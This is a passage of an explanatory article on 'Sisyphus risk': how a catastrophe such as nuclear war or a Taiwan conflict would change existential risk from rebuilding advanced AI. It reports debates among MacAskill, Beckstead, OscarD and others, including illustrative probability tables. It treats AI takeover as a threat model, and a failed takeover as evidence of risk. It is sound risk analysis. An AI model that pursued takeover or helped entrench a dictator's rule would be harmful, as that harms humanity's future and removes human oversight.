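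If survivors draw only narrow lessons from the catastrophe, its cause matters a great deal. A failed AI takeover would give them a vivid reason to fear AI. But if someone had started a nuclear war to prevent a takeover, the survivors would never have seen one. They might well conclude that the people who had warned about AI were the danger, and rebuild it with less caution than before.

#### Extra time

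Mindermann also pointed out that people who expect AI to arrive before institutions are ready might see a catastrophe as the only way to gain enough time. He suggested that humanity might at best get a few hundred more years of social progress before facing AI again, but called this fairly optimistic. An answer on the forum page *What are the surviving worlds like* describes the same scenario after a nuclear war or a bioweapon attack.

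Beckstead replies that researchers can't do much about a technology decades before it arrives, because they don't yet know what work it will need. Much current safety research is about large language models, which nobody had built when he wrote in 2015, and this supports his point. He also replies that a catastrophe could slow social progress as much as technology, so survivors might have an extra century but spend it under worse governments.

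He worries especially about AI built by less capable and less thoughtful scientists in a violent world, under an authoritarian regime. MacAskill has similar concerns about governance, and adds that survivors might be poorer and have fewer resources. He thinks a second attempt would probably go worse because today's society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. As an illustration, he uses a risk of 5% the first time and 20% the second. With the earlier values of *d* and *r*, destruction would raise existential risk from 5% to about 20%.

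Someone who thinks today's developers are unusually reckless would reach the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning. If the first attempt is worse than average, a typical second one should be better. People who disagree about destruction may therefore disagree mainly about how well the present world is doing, and there is no other world to compare it with.

### Chance and uncertainty

Sisyphus risk would be much smaller if the danger from AI were a fixed fact that people don't yet know. One reader compared a fair coin, which may land differently each time, with a coin that has either two heads or two tails. If you don't know which kind the second coin is, one toss is enough to learn how every later toss will land. Alignment might be like the second coin, in that enough data and effort would either always solve it or never solve it. If so, a civilisation that has succeeded once would succeed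 again. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) also distinguishes risk from uncertainty when discussing the chance that AI destroys humanity.

Another reader added that most people's beliefs fall somewhere in between, because they are unsure how large the element of chance is. If *x* is the true risk of each attempt, the expected risk of a second attempt after one success is

average of x(1 − x) / average of (1 − x)

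The table applies this to four sets of beliefs, with the risk of the first attempt set at 10% in each. The last column covers cases where the first attempt goes wrong but humanity survives, such as a failed takeover.

| Belief about the true risk of each attempt | Second risk after a success | Second risk after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Equally likely to be 0% or 20% | 8.9% | 20% |
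| 80% likely to be 0%, 20% likely to be 50% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 90% likely to be 0%, 10% likely to be 100% | 0% | 100% |

MacAskill accepted that, for this reason, a second attempt should be less risky than the first. But he replied that anyone who discounts Sisyphus risk on these grounds should also discount the value of alignment work today, because that work is of little use if AI is almost sure to be safe, or almost sure to be fatal, and nobody can change that. A third reader objected that a world where AI is safe whatever anyone does still matters, because other catastrophes would then be the main threat to a good future.

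The objection does not support destroying the AI industry. If the industry is destroyed before the first attempt, survivors learn nothing about how an attempt would turn out, so the risk stays at 10% in every row. If every attempt at advanced AI would go wrong, a delay only postpones the result. Destruction could help only by changing the underlying risk, for instance if survivors used the time to find a safer way to build AI. A failed takeover would be evidence of a higher risk, because survivors would have seen one attempt go wrong.

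### Setbacks of ten years

MacAskill's 100-year threshold may leave out the most likely setbacks. One reader suggested that losing even ten years could force a society to repeat much of the dangerous period, and that disasters of this size are more likely than larger ones. Another proposed asking instead whether the setback destroys every aligned superintelligence. A society that had lived with aligned AI for two centuries could lose 100 years of progress and still have aligned AI, while a society that had built it five years earlier could lose it in a ten-year setback.

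A short setback can add as much existential risk as a much longer but less likely one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance of a century-long setback, after which the second attempt carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a ten-year setback, after which the risk is only 5% because most of the researchers and institutions are still there. Each possibility adds about one percentage point to existential risk.

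Someone hoping to delay AI might prefer a ten-year setback too. If a regional loss had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity and AI was certain to return, the loss would lower the total risk whenever it reduced a 10% risk from AI to less than 9.9%. Most safety researchers would survive and could keep working, but so could most AI developers, since the accelerators outside East Asia could still train large models. A war over Taiwan would also leave the United States and China less willing to cooperate, and each might hurry to build advanced AI before the other recovered. Ten years without new fabs might therefore allow much less than ten years of extra safety work.

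### Whether democracy and good values would return

A second attempt could go badly even if the survivors solved alignment, because they might align AI with a dictator. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that today's level of democracy owes a lot to luck, so rerunning history would probably produce less of it. He also expects people after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open to new moral ideas.

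In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) disputes the idea that catastrophe would hit democracies hardest. A nuclear war would devastate Russia and China as well as the United States and Europe. The regions likely to suffer least include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. OscarD got this list partly by asking language models, but King and Jones's five leading candidates for keeping an industrial society are also all democracies. The pattern wouldn't hold for every catastrophe, since a pandemic needn't spare democracies and a regional loss would strike Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

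Democracies may also recover faster. *Social Resilience to Nuclear Winter* compares 20 societies that lived through a sudden cold period from about 536 to 556, when the climate resembled what models predict after a regional nuclear war. It finds that broad political participation was a key part of their resilience, although the sample is small and none of these societies depended on a power grid. *Democratic resilience* also concludes that societies with more participation have fared better in the past, but notes that democracy now seems to be stagnating or declining.

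OscarD thinks the survivors whose economies grow fastest could have the most influence. On this view, if a few dozen separate communities survive, most could become dictatorships without settling the outcome, as long as the first to industrialise is a democracy. A forum commenter worried that this might not hold if most of the world had Soviet-style economies that refused to trade with the others, but also noted that democracy first spread when there were almost no democracies.

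Communities that had lost democracy might invent it again. OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations, score how democratic each was, and judge whether it had got the idea from another. Four seem to have developed democracy independently: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala in Mexico. If each of 30 isolated communities had a 4 in 74 chance, the chance that at least one would do so is

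1 − (70/74)³⁰ ≈ 81%

OscarD calls the data weak evidence. Many of the 74 civilisations were in contact with one another, so they weren't independent cases, and one small democracy might have no influence on who builds AI. If recovery took decades or a couple of centuries, remembering democracy would probably matter more than reinventing it, because people in Australia would still know how their grandparents' elections had worked.

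Opinions about values in general are even less settled. In *Odds of recovering values after collapse*, Aldred (2022) asked readers to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers, and to estimate how many would end up with better values. One commenter guessed 55, with worse values in the other 45. The same commenter recalled a discussion group's uncomfortable conclusion that someone about 70% confident of better values might think a collapse acceptable or even desirable.

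Much of the disagreement was about whether the present world has been lucky. One side pointed out that the Nazi, Soviet or Japanese empires could have become dominant. The other replied that a different history might also have led to a more egalitarian view of economics or, much earlier, to a broader idea of how to improve the world. OscarD expects values to decline somewhat towards the historical average, but not all the way, because survivors would inherit ideas such as the wrongness of slavery. OscarD thinks ruthless people might do well in the first months by looting, but expects cooperative communities to do better over several years.

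In a reply to OscarD, David Denkenberger warned that even a temporary decline could become permanent. A worldwide totalitarian government might take power and never lose it, or people with worse values might build AGI and pass those values on to it. A southern government that rebuilt advanced AI 40 years after a nuclear war might still be ruling under emergency powers. Democracy might have returned in another 50 years, but by then the AI could be enforcing that government's laws.
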